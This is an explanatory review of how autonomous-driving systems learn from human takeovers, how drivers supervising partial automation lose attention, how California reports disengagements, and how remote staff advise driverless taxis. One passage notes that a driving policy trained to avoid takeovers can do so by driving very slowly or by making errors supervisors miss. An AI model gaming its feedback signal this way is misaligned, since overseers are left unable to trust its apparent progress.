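The assumption behind the extra pairs holds only briefly. A sharp turn that avoids a collision now may put the car off the road half a second later. Cai and colleagues got the best results by extending each correction over four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and performance fell when they extended it much further. In tests with a trained network in place of the human, the success rate was 81% with the full method, 42% without the preference pairs, and 4% with the pairs but no direct imitation.

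Two further studies used takeovers that involved no people. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy first to imitate an expert's corrections and then to prefer them to its own actions. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, the success rate rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. After one round, imitation alone reached 29.82%, preference training alone 33.18% and both together 34.88%. Gains stopped after the fourth round.

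Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also used the second before each takeover. The expert had not yet acted, so they had no better action to train on and instead gave the policy, which produces words as well as driving commands, a sentence such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The full method scored 89.72 on the same benchmark, 4.93 more than the starting policy, and its average time to collision was 11.76% longer.

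The expert in both studies was a rule-based planner that read the exact position of every road user from the simulator. Gao and colleagues chose it partly for its consistency. The results therefore show what a policy can learn from prompt, expert corrections, which a tired driver cannot supply.

Feedback can also come from people outside the car, such as pedestrians, who may object to driving that a supervisor inside would never override. In *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, Fox and Ludvig (2024) asked 124 participants to judge how a simulated vehicle behaved towards pedestrians at a crossing, and repeatedly adjusted the vehicle's rewards to reflect those judgements. The participants' judgements of the vehicle became much more favourable at first.

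### Imperfect takeovers from real roads

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, and 11,162 recordings were usable. Most takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

Ren and colleagues expected many of these recordings to be poor training examples, because drivers react late or interrupt a manoeuvre that was fine. Their software therefore generates alternative paths for each moment. Some start the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Others randomly vary the policy's own plans, in case the takeover was unnecessary. A separate network learns to score paths higher when they are close to what the car or the driver actually did, but also to score a recorded path lower if a takeover followed within six seconds.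 In the six seconds before a takeover, an alternative replaces the recorded path as the training target if it scores clearly higher, which happened for 34% of the targets.

The test of the retrained policy used 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from takeovers kept out of training. The original policy succeeded in 416 scenes (70.87%), a policy that copied the takeovers directly in 442 (75.30%), and the policy retrained with the new method in 479 (81.60%).

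Copying the takeovers made the policy slightly worse in scenes where another car cut in and in scenes where it had to pass an obstacle with traffic oncoming. One would expect this if some takeovers teach the wrong behavior, but the drops were only five scenes and one scene, respectively, so they may be due to chance. The new method improved on the original policy in both kinds of scene.

The method's lead over copying depends heavily on its settings. With three time shifts for each correction instead of five, success was 75.93%, barely above the score for copying. Ren and colleagues compared settings on the same scenes they used for the main result, so part of the lead may come from settings that happen to suit those scenes. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, which makes the test unrealistic when a driver would have braked or given way.

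### Fewer takeovers and safer driving

On the Tianjin campus, the main evidence of progress was that takeovers became rarer. But a takeover usually requires the car to do something worrying and the supervisor to respond, so takeovers can become rarer because either happens less often. If a policy makes 20 errors an hour and the supervisor responds to 90% of them, there are 18 takeovers an hour. A later count of 9 could mean that the policy makes 10 errors an hour under an equally alert supervisor, or that it still makes 20 and the supervisor responds to only 45%. Supervisors may grow used to a car's habits and tolerate them, or stop watching closely. Counts of interventions on public roads have the same weakness.

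Traffic also affects the number of takeovers. The campus vehicle needed more of them at 50,000 steps because the roads had become harder, so the increase doesn't mean it was driving worse.

An inattentive supervisor also spoils the training data. H-DSAC does not assign −1 to an error that nobody overrides. Expert Intervention Learning, as Schwager and colleagues describe it, treats every situation without an intervention as good, so a missed error becomes an example to follow. Takeovers would fall while the policy learned to repeat its errors, and a developer who tracked only the takeover rate would wrongly conclude that the policy was improving.

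A policy trained to avoid takeovers can do so by driving well, but also by driving so slowly that nobody needs to step in, as HACO tended to do, or by making mistakes that supervisors rarely notice.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the simulator results for H-DSAC, because Li and colleagues tested the finished policy without a supervisor and counted arrivals and crashes. On real roads, researchers could have a second person review the recordings for errors the supervisor let pass, without knowing which version of the software was driving. They could also stage harmless errors during training to measure how often the supervisor responds. If the response rate held steady while takeovers fell on the same route in similar traffic, a better policy would be the more likely explanation.

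Drivers may also take over less often because the car has adapted to their preferences, as in the Porsche study. Drivers were adjusting or overriding the standard cruise control 54.68% of the time, compared with 22.97% for the version that learned from them. Everyone drove the standard version first, so some of the drop may be due to practice with the simulator.

### Late, wrong and inconsistent corrections

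Even attentive supervisors react after something has gone wrong. Ren and colleagues handle this by moving the correction earlier, while H-DSAC spreads the −1 backwards in time, whether or not the earlier driving was at fault. If another car cuts in without warning and the supervisor brakes, the driving in the second before also gets a low value, even though nothing was wrong with it. Many similar drives without an incident will dilute this error, but a rare event may have few such drives.

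Supervisors also disagree. Suppose ten supervisors meet the same obstacle. Seven pass it on the left and three on the right, each overriding a policy that was about to take the other side. Passing on the left gets seven labels of +1 and three of −1, an average of 0.4, and passing on the right averages −0.4. The policy will learn to go left, but with less confidence than it would have from any one supervisor's labels. If the supervisors split evenly, both sides average zero and the corrections don't show which to choose, even though every correction was safe.

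Some driver inputs are mistakes. The Porsche cruise control learned from every pedal press, including accidental ones, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues propose that the car learn only from adjustments that a driver makes repeatedly at the same place. This would filter out accidental inputs but not bad habits. It would also discard a single takeover that prevents a rare crash, so it is better suited to learning driver preferences than safety.

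Two studies suggest that human error is less of a problem. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), supervisors need only common sense, and a policy can improve even when their actions are undesirable. Shi and colleagues compared experienced and inexperienced drivers as supervisors and found little difference, with driving scores of 35.6 and 34.5 on long routes. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since almost anyone can see that a car has taken the wrong turning. The comparison did not test subtle errors or tired supervisors. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, but acknowledge that real people often don't.

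A policy may sometimes do better than its supervisor. In field tests for *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the expert usually stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in from the side. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the policy learned to steer behind the other vehicle instead and made fewer unnecessary stops. With HACO, by contrast, the policy kept its supervisors' caution.

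One way to allow such improvement is to learn from the moment of a takeover and rely less on what the person does next. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of an intervention as a penalty and does not assume that the correction was nearly ideal. Braking too hard after taking over then does less harm to training, but an unnecessary takeover still penalises good driving.

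### Trust in the retrained car

None of these training trials measured whether anyone trusted the car more afterwards. In *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*, Emami, Almeida and colleagues (2024) write that human guidance can build public trust faster. They offer this as a reason to involve people but do not measure it. Sirius, a robot-learning method also described in *UniIntervene++*, treats takeovers as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. This interpretation is doubtful because takeovers often have other causes.

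Better driving would probably raise trust in the long run, but the supervisors may be a poor group to test this on. They have spent hours watching for errors and correcting them, which may itself lower trust, as the photograph experiments suggested. Ordinary drivers who receive the new software would be a better group to study, and researchers would need to ask them about the situations that the update changed.

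The Porsche study comes closest, although it measured satisfaction. Overall satisfaction was 4.27 out of 5 with the version that learned, compared with 3.69 with the standard version. Several drivers preferred the learning version's speeds but rated the standard version higher overall, mainly because the learning version did not explain what it was doing. It might show a set speed of 70 km/h while driving faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier lap. These drivers had at least made the adjustments themselves. Ren and colleagues propose sending cars already on the road updates trained on other people's takeovers. Such an update would change the car's behaviour for drivers who had no part in the corrections and might not know that anything had changed.

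## Drivers supervising automation on public roads

A driver can correct the car, or supply a useful training example, only after noticing that something is wrong. The supervisor on the Tianjin campus had to stay alert for two or three hours, while owners of partially automated cars have to stay alert on every trip, mostly on roads where nothing happens. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation in the US, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two studies of how people adapt to this role over a month.

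### A month with Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Cameras filmed the driver's face and hands and the road ahead. Autopilot measured attention mainly by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, it gave louder warnings, and eventually it slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

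The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles, and 98% of these ended at the first, silent stage. The rates in the table are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
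| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers received 26% more first-stage reminders per mile than in the first week, but 64% fewer escalated warnings. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the warnings escalate and replaced long lapses with shorter, more frequent ones. The video supports this. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing something unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder also did so about a second sooner.

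The long lapses became rarer, so a manufacturer that tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that its customers were supervising the car much better. Mueller and colleagues regard the decline as evidence that strong safeguards can shape behaviour, but it is unclear whether the drivers were safer overall. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a press release on both studies, notes that longer lapses carry a higher crash risk, but that very frequent short ones may leave too little useful attention in between.

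The evidence is mixed for Mueller and colleagues' further claim that drivers learned to respond faster. First-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter after the first week, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) as in week 1 (2.77).

A reminder is an imperfect sign of inattention, because in about half the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The researchers analysed behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after, so the study can't show how attention changed over whole trips. It is also weak evidence of how common extreme neglect is, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

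### Volvo drivers with and without automation

The second study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), compared automated and manual driving by the same 29 volunteers, who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into groups of 10, 10 and 9.

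All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist on increased from the first half of the month to the second. It did not increase in the third group, but only because its members were already highly distracted at the start. While using Pilot Assist, they spent more than 30% of their time on other activities throughout the month.

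The third group had the latest software, including revised attention reminders, but it also consisted only of people who drove a lot on motorways, because the researchers had changed whom they recruited. Its results therefore don't necessarily mean that the new reminders failed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers became distracted sooner because they spent so much time in conditions that the automation handles well. This would fit the loop in which uneventful driving raises trust and trust increases reliance. However, neither month-long study measured trust, and the Volvo drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Some may have switched it on because they already wanted to use their phones, for example to answer a message.

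### Newer systems and Tesla's own figures

The cars in the month-long study ran Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022. They had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention. Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives on city streets but still requires constant supervision, uses a cabin camera as well as the steering-wheel sensor. The rates of reminders and escalations in the table therefore don't apply to it. Drivers may still learn what the new monitoring responds to, as they did with the old, but finding out how far this undermines the monitoring would require a study of the current software.

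Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application for approval in Europe, gives figures on the newer system. Across 513 million lane changes in North America, the car had warned the driver about inattention within the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of cases. Tesla interprets this as high attentiveness. But 2.5% is about 13 million lane changes, and a low warning rate shows that drivers are attentive only if the monitoring detects most lapses. In the Autopilot study, escalated warnings became rarer while drivers spent more time looking away around the time of the reminders.

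Tesla also reports that major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent, depending on the type of road, with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Owners decide when to use the system, and if they drive manually in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the manual figures will include more dangerous driving. Tesla's comparison with the US average, about 5.1 million miles per major collision against 0.7 million, is even harder to interpret because the cars and drivers differ too. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends judging the driver and automation together against clearly defined baselines.

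IIHS (2024) found no clear evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in Nissan Rogues or in similar BMWs, although the cars were five to eleven years old and newer systems may do better. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without any crash-avoidance features, while those with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 54% fewer. But the apparent benefit of lane centring was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for partial automation. Headlights may explain some of it, because the differences were greatest in the dark and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

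Individual crashes can reveal problems that averages hide, but only if investigators publish what happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two people died in US crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The public can't tell from the crash reports why the cars had stopped, because Tesla redacted the reasons.

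Supervision also depends on who is driving. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver with Tesla's requirement that the driver watch the road. The people who would gain most from help with driving may be the least able to take over when the automation fails.

### The crash in Tempe

People paid to supervise a car can also become inattentive. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites the crash as an early example of the danger of drivers becoming inattentive during automated driving.

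The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was looking at her mobile phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also faulted Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent complacency.

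Uber relied on a human operator to correct the car's mistakes, and the operator did not do so in time. The finding against the company matters as much as the one against the operator, because an employer can predict that attention will decline even if it can't predict when a particular person will look away. Most of the Volvo drivers became more distracted within weeks, even though they were driving themselves and their families around rather than repeating a test route. Replacing an inattentive operator would therefore leave much of the risk unless the company also checked on and supported the next one.

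### Steering together

Attention reminders respond to a lapse after it has begun. Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the steering, which is cooperation at the level of execution. Some systems let the driver move the car a little to one side of the lane while the automation stays on, but in others the same movement switches off lane centring.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car when the driver steers. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one video the road was clear, in another the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third the pickup and trailer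 had been weaving in and out of their lane. The table compares owners whose systems allow shared steering with the other owners.

| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Steady pickup and trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup and trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

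These percentages are relative. For example, if half the owners of the other systems would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the weaving pickup, a 48% reduction would mean that about a quarter of the owners with shared steering would have done so.

Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the automation back on. But most owners believed that their system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. Drivers who believe this have no conscious reason to avoid touching the wheel. Mueller therefore describes the influence as implicit, which could mean that repeated interruptions discourage steering even in people who couldn't explain why.

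The owners also chose their cars. People who like to steer may have bought a Ford or a Nissan, which could explain why they were more willing to steer even on a clear road. A general preference for holding the wheel can't fully explain the results on hands, because the two groups gave similar answers about hands on the clear road and differed only when the pickup appeared. One group might still be more cautious about hazards for reasons unrelated to its cars.

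Survey answers show what drivers say they would do, and the month-long studies suggest that drivers' habits can drift away from what they know they should do. To test the effect of shared steering, researchers could randomly assign drivers to two versions of the same car, one with shared steering and one without, and film what they do near real hazards. If the survey's result held up, it would mean that letting drivers make small steering corrections without switching off the automation makes them readier to make large ones.

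### Why drivers switch the automation off

For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, the earlier version of Full Self-Driving, about why they switched the automation off and when it switched itself off. Nordhoff sorted their reasons into 35 subcategories under five headings. The numbers below are totals of the subcategory counts.

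| Source of the disengagement | Examples | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's state or plans | Tiredness, hurry, wanting to drive for fun | 57 |
| The driver's view of the automation | Expecting a failure, sudden braking, a wrong route | 516 |
| Other people | A nervous passenger, an angry driver behind | 54 |
| What the car detects about the driver | Inattention, speeding | 37 |
| Conditions beyond the automation's ability | Bad weather, objects in the road, merging lanes | 495 |

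Distrust appears in this scheme mainly in one subcategory, anticipated failure, where Nordhoff groups it with discomfort and feeling unsafe. That subcategory has 138 mentions, about 12% of the total. Distrust may also have contributed to other disengagements, such as those at junctions, so the 12% does not measure its share. But many reasons for disengaging clearly have nothing to do with distrust. A driver who switches the automation off to enjoy a mountain road may trust it completely, and one who switches it off when tired may understand better than most that the car needs supervision.

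Drivers also switch off automation because of other people's reactions. One driver turned FSD Beta off when a woman was standing at a corner with her dog, because the car might turn badly and look foolish. Others did so because a passenger was frightened or because hesitating at a junction annoyed the traffic behind. One found supervision tiresome and said, "I don't want to babysit the car, so I'd rather just drive myself." If software learned from these disengagements as though each one marked a driving error, it would mistake embarrassment and a liking for acceleration for safety concerns.

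The interviews also show how drivers who stop using the automation out of distrust can still find out that it has improved. After one car braked violently on a motorway in perfect weather, its driver stopped using the automation for about a month. Another driver stopped using any software version that did something bad several times, but tested each new version on the same stretches of road. Owners who follow updates less closely may never run such a test.

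Nordhoff's counts are rough. A computer counted a reason when words for it appeared within ten words of a term for switching the automation off. Embarrassment had a count of only 2, although the article quotes three people describing it and included only reasons that at least five people mentioned. The counts also measure how often people talked about something, which may differ from how often it happened. Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the respondents were men. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), many people considered FSD Beta more error-prone than the supervised version that followed, so the counts of complaints about particular manoeuvres are probably out of date. Software updates are less likely to eliminate reasons such as tiredness, hurry and nervous passengers.

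### What happens during a takeover

Recordings from cars don't depend on drivers' memories. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers. Each clip covers ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About two thirds of the clips involved manufacturers' own systems, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars.

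Wang and Zhou analysed drivers' behaviour in only 6,206 clips. They discarded clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, and clips whose context was unclear. This removed more than 60% of the takeovers before the researchers looked for signs of a conflict with other traffic, which is a further reason not to treat every takeover as the driver's judgement of the car.

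In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off. A log that records only the switch-off misses the start of these corrections. Software trained on such a log would learn to respond later than the driver did, unless its developers shifted the corrections earlier, as Ren and colleagues did.

The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 events, the gap was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

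This shows that a takeover starts a correction that takes time to work, so emergency braking and collision warnings still matter after the automation disengages. It doesn't show that taking over made matters worse, because Wang and Zhou selected events in which the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead, and the gap would normally keep shrinking until the driver had braked hard enough.

The researchers also asked whether drivers take over when the car approaches others more aggressively than a person would. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the automated approach that came before. In this model, drivers respond to looming (closing speed relative to remaining distance) and brake harder at high speeds and short gaps. The automation was more likely to disengage when the real car produced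 more looming than the simulated human would have. Drivers may therefore often take over because they reasonably judge that the car is braking too late, though the comparison can't distinguish a dangerous approach from one that merely differs from the driver's style. The drivers had agreed to record or share their trips, and may be more interested in the technology than most owners.

### California's disengagement reports

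From 2014, California required companies with permits to test higher levels of automation to report every year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern, and to describe the circumstances. The last annual figures, published in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

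The DMV warns that it did not design the disengagement reports for comparing companies, and ranking companies by miles per disengagement can mislead. Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each, and the software makes 100 questionable decisions in each test. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 100 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so 20 times. The first company averages 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second 5,000. The second seems five times better, although its software is the same and its drivers left themselves less time to prevent a crash.

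A public ranking of companies by takeovers per mile would reward them for telling drivers to wait before taking over. Routes also distort the comparison, since a mile in a crowded city centre is harder to drive than one on an empty suburban road. Following a single company over time avoids some of these differences, but takeovers can still fall because supervisors become more tolerant or less alert, as also happens in policy training.

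California's disengagement reports omitted much of the automated driving on the state's roads. They excluded systems below Level 3, so they did not count the times Tesla owners took over from Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) states that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Companies also did not have to report disengagements from services operating under deployment permits.

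California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some taking effect at once and others in stages (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules replace disengagement reports with counts of system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, alongside miles driven and more detailed collision reports. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped the old reports because they did not provide meaningful insight into safety. Those reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers, and companies had objected to the burden of reporting these.

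During tests with a driver on board, a company now has to report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the automation from driving reliably. This makes the count depend less on how cautious the driver is, but someone must still decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car holds its speed beside a merging truck because its software gave the merge a low probability, every component may be working as designed. The company could reasonably leave the driver's takeover out of its report, even though the prediction was wrong and the driver may have prevented a crash.

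Instruments can measure hard braking without the driver having to explain why they acted. The DMV's February proposal defined it as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. This gives every company the same threshold, but the measure still doesn't isolate the quality of the software, because an alert driver who slows down early can prevent a hard-braking event, and a car that fails to brake at all won't record one.

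For vehicles without a driver on board, the state counts immobilisations, in which people may have to move the vehicle in person or remotely. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, police officers have also been able to issue notices for alleged traffic violations since 1 July 2026, and manufacturers must respond within 72 hours. An officer has to be there to see the violation, but the company's own supervisor no longer decides whether it counts.

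The California DMV also requires a test driver to monitor the surroundings, supervise the car and its automation, and be able to take over immediately. The operator in Tempe had essentially the same job. Defining these duties clearly makes it easier to assign responsibility after a failure, but the company still has to check during the drive whether the driver is watching.

### How many miles would be enough

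Counting deaths instead of takeovers would avoid disputes about thresholds, but deaths are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the resulting problem widely known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the US were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that automated cars cause deaths independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is

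e^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars must drive far enough that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding any deaths:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

All the companies testing in California together would need about 30 years to cover this distance at the latest annual rate of 9 million miles. They would need about 61 years at the previous year's rate of 4,498,066 miles, reported in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nine million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate. California requires 50,000 test miles in each phase before a company can move a light vehicle towards commercial service, which is about 1/5,500 of the distance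 needed. Testing over 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults, but for rare fatal ones the state has to rely on other evidence, such as the structured safety case that the new rules also require.

A car whose true death rate was half that of human drivers would still have a 78% chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. A major software update changes the car, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence of its safety afterward.

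Measuring more frequent events takes far fewer miles. With a benchmark of one major collision per 0.7 million miles, the US average that Tesla uses, about 2.1 million miles without one would be enough. Takeovers are even more frequent, so they are an appealing measure of safety. But a fall in takeovers is evidence of fewer deaths only if the two are related in a known way, and this relation changes with the supervisor, the instructions and the road.

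Partial automation has already covered the necessary distance. Tesla reports more than 6.5 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), about 24 times the 275 million in the calculation. The obstacle for this system is finding a fair comparison, and even a perfect one would measure the driver and the software together. A crash that the driver prevents by braking counts in favour of both. To estimate how the software would perform alone, researchers would need to know how many crashes drivers had prevented, which they cannot determine from collision figures or a plain count of takeovers.

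## Remote human advice to driverless cars

A driverless taxi's record can still reflect people's decisions as well as its software's, because the taxi can send questions to staff in an operations centre, and their answers can determine what it does next. Nobody on board is responsible for catching a wrong answer, and the staff have only seconds to make sense of a street in another state or country.

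### From question to answer

The fullest descriptions of this work come from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) covers Aurora's driverless trucks. A letter by Ryan McNamara, dated the same day, covers Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, whose taxis are discussed here. A request from a Waymo car goes roughly as follows.

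1. The car comes to an ambiguous scene, such as a blocked lane. It may stop or keep moving. The software may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check.
2. The request goes to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers. Some requests only concern whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".
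4. Meanwhile the software goes on driving. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent has answered.
5. If an answer does arrive in time, the software uses it or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

McNamara gives an example in which the software delayed following an agent's advice. The agent had suggested a route, but a cyclist was about to enter it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged.

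When a Motional car asks a remote agent for help, it usually stops or slows right down and sends its own plan with the question. The agent approves the plan or proposes another, such as two lane changes to get around a queue at a pick-up area. If an Aurora truck gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

An answer from remote staff can also affect later drives. Motional writes in its reply to Markey that plans its staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data". A wrong answer could then affect how the whole fleet drives, as a mistaken takeover can, unless a reviewer catches it.

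### Advice and remote driving

SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers or brakes the vehicle. Waymo's cars operate at SAE Level 4, which allows remote assistance. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the service does not rely on remote drivers and that no one continuously monitors the cars. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. According to McNamara, nobody had used this tool outside training by February 2026.

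Tesla goes further and allows its staff to take direct control of a robotaxi that is stationary or nearly so, and drive it at up to 10 mph. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Delays matter more here than for advice, because the person has to react to what the video shows. At 10 mph, a delay of 0.3 seconds puts the car 1.3 metres ahead of where the video shows it.

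Waymo's safety chief told a Senate committee in early February that remote staff provide guidance and that their information is "just one additional input". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one computer input among many. He thinks the distinction between guidance and driving lets companies avoid the real question. In his view, someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and he mentions a reported Waymo mishap in which a remote assistant did so. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help might count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds.

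In a letter and a blog post, both from 17 February, Waymo denies using remote drivers. It says that its agents act only on request, usually for seconds, and that the software remains in control and can reject their advice. McNamara adds that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance. An expert quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* objects that there is no ongoing independent check that daily practice matches the company's description.

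The Level 2 label fits badly, because Waymo's agents don't watch the road continuously or step in unprompted. But Koopman is right that an agent's influence depends on how the software uses the agent's input. If a car sets off whenever the agent reports a green light, then however the company describes the job, the agent has in effect decided that the car should go.

Koopman would rather ask whether the car and its remote helpers are safe enough together. Waymo has some evidence on this. McNamara reports that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Those miles include any remote help, so the figure covers the car and its helpers together, but it leaves out dangerous mistakes that didn't end in a crash.

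### The school bus in Austin

One such mistake occurred on 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning. An empty Waymo taxi was heading east along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, when it came to a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped.

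NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a driverless taxi that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. The taxi then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

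The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The question combined two others, so the answer could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing and concluded that this was allowed. Outdated video is a less likely cause. The bus's arms were still out when the taxi set off, so the video would have had to date from before the bus turned on its signals.

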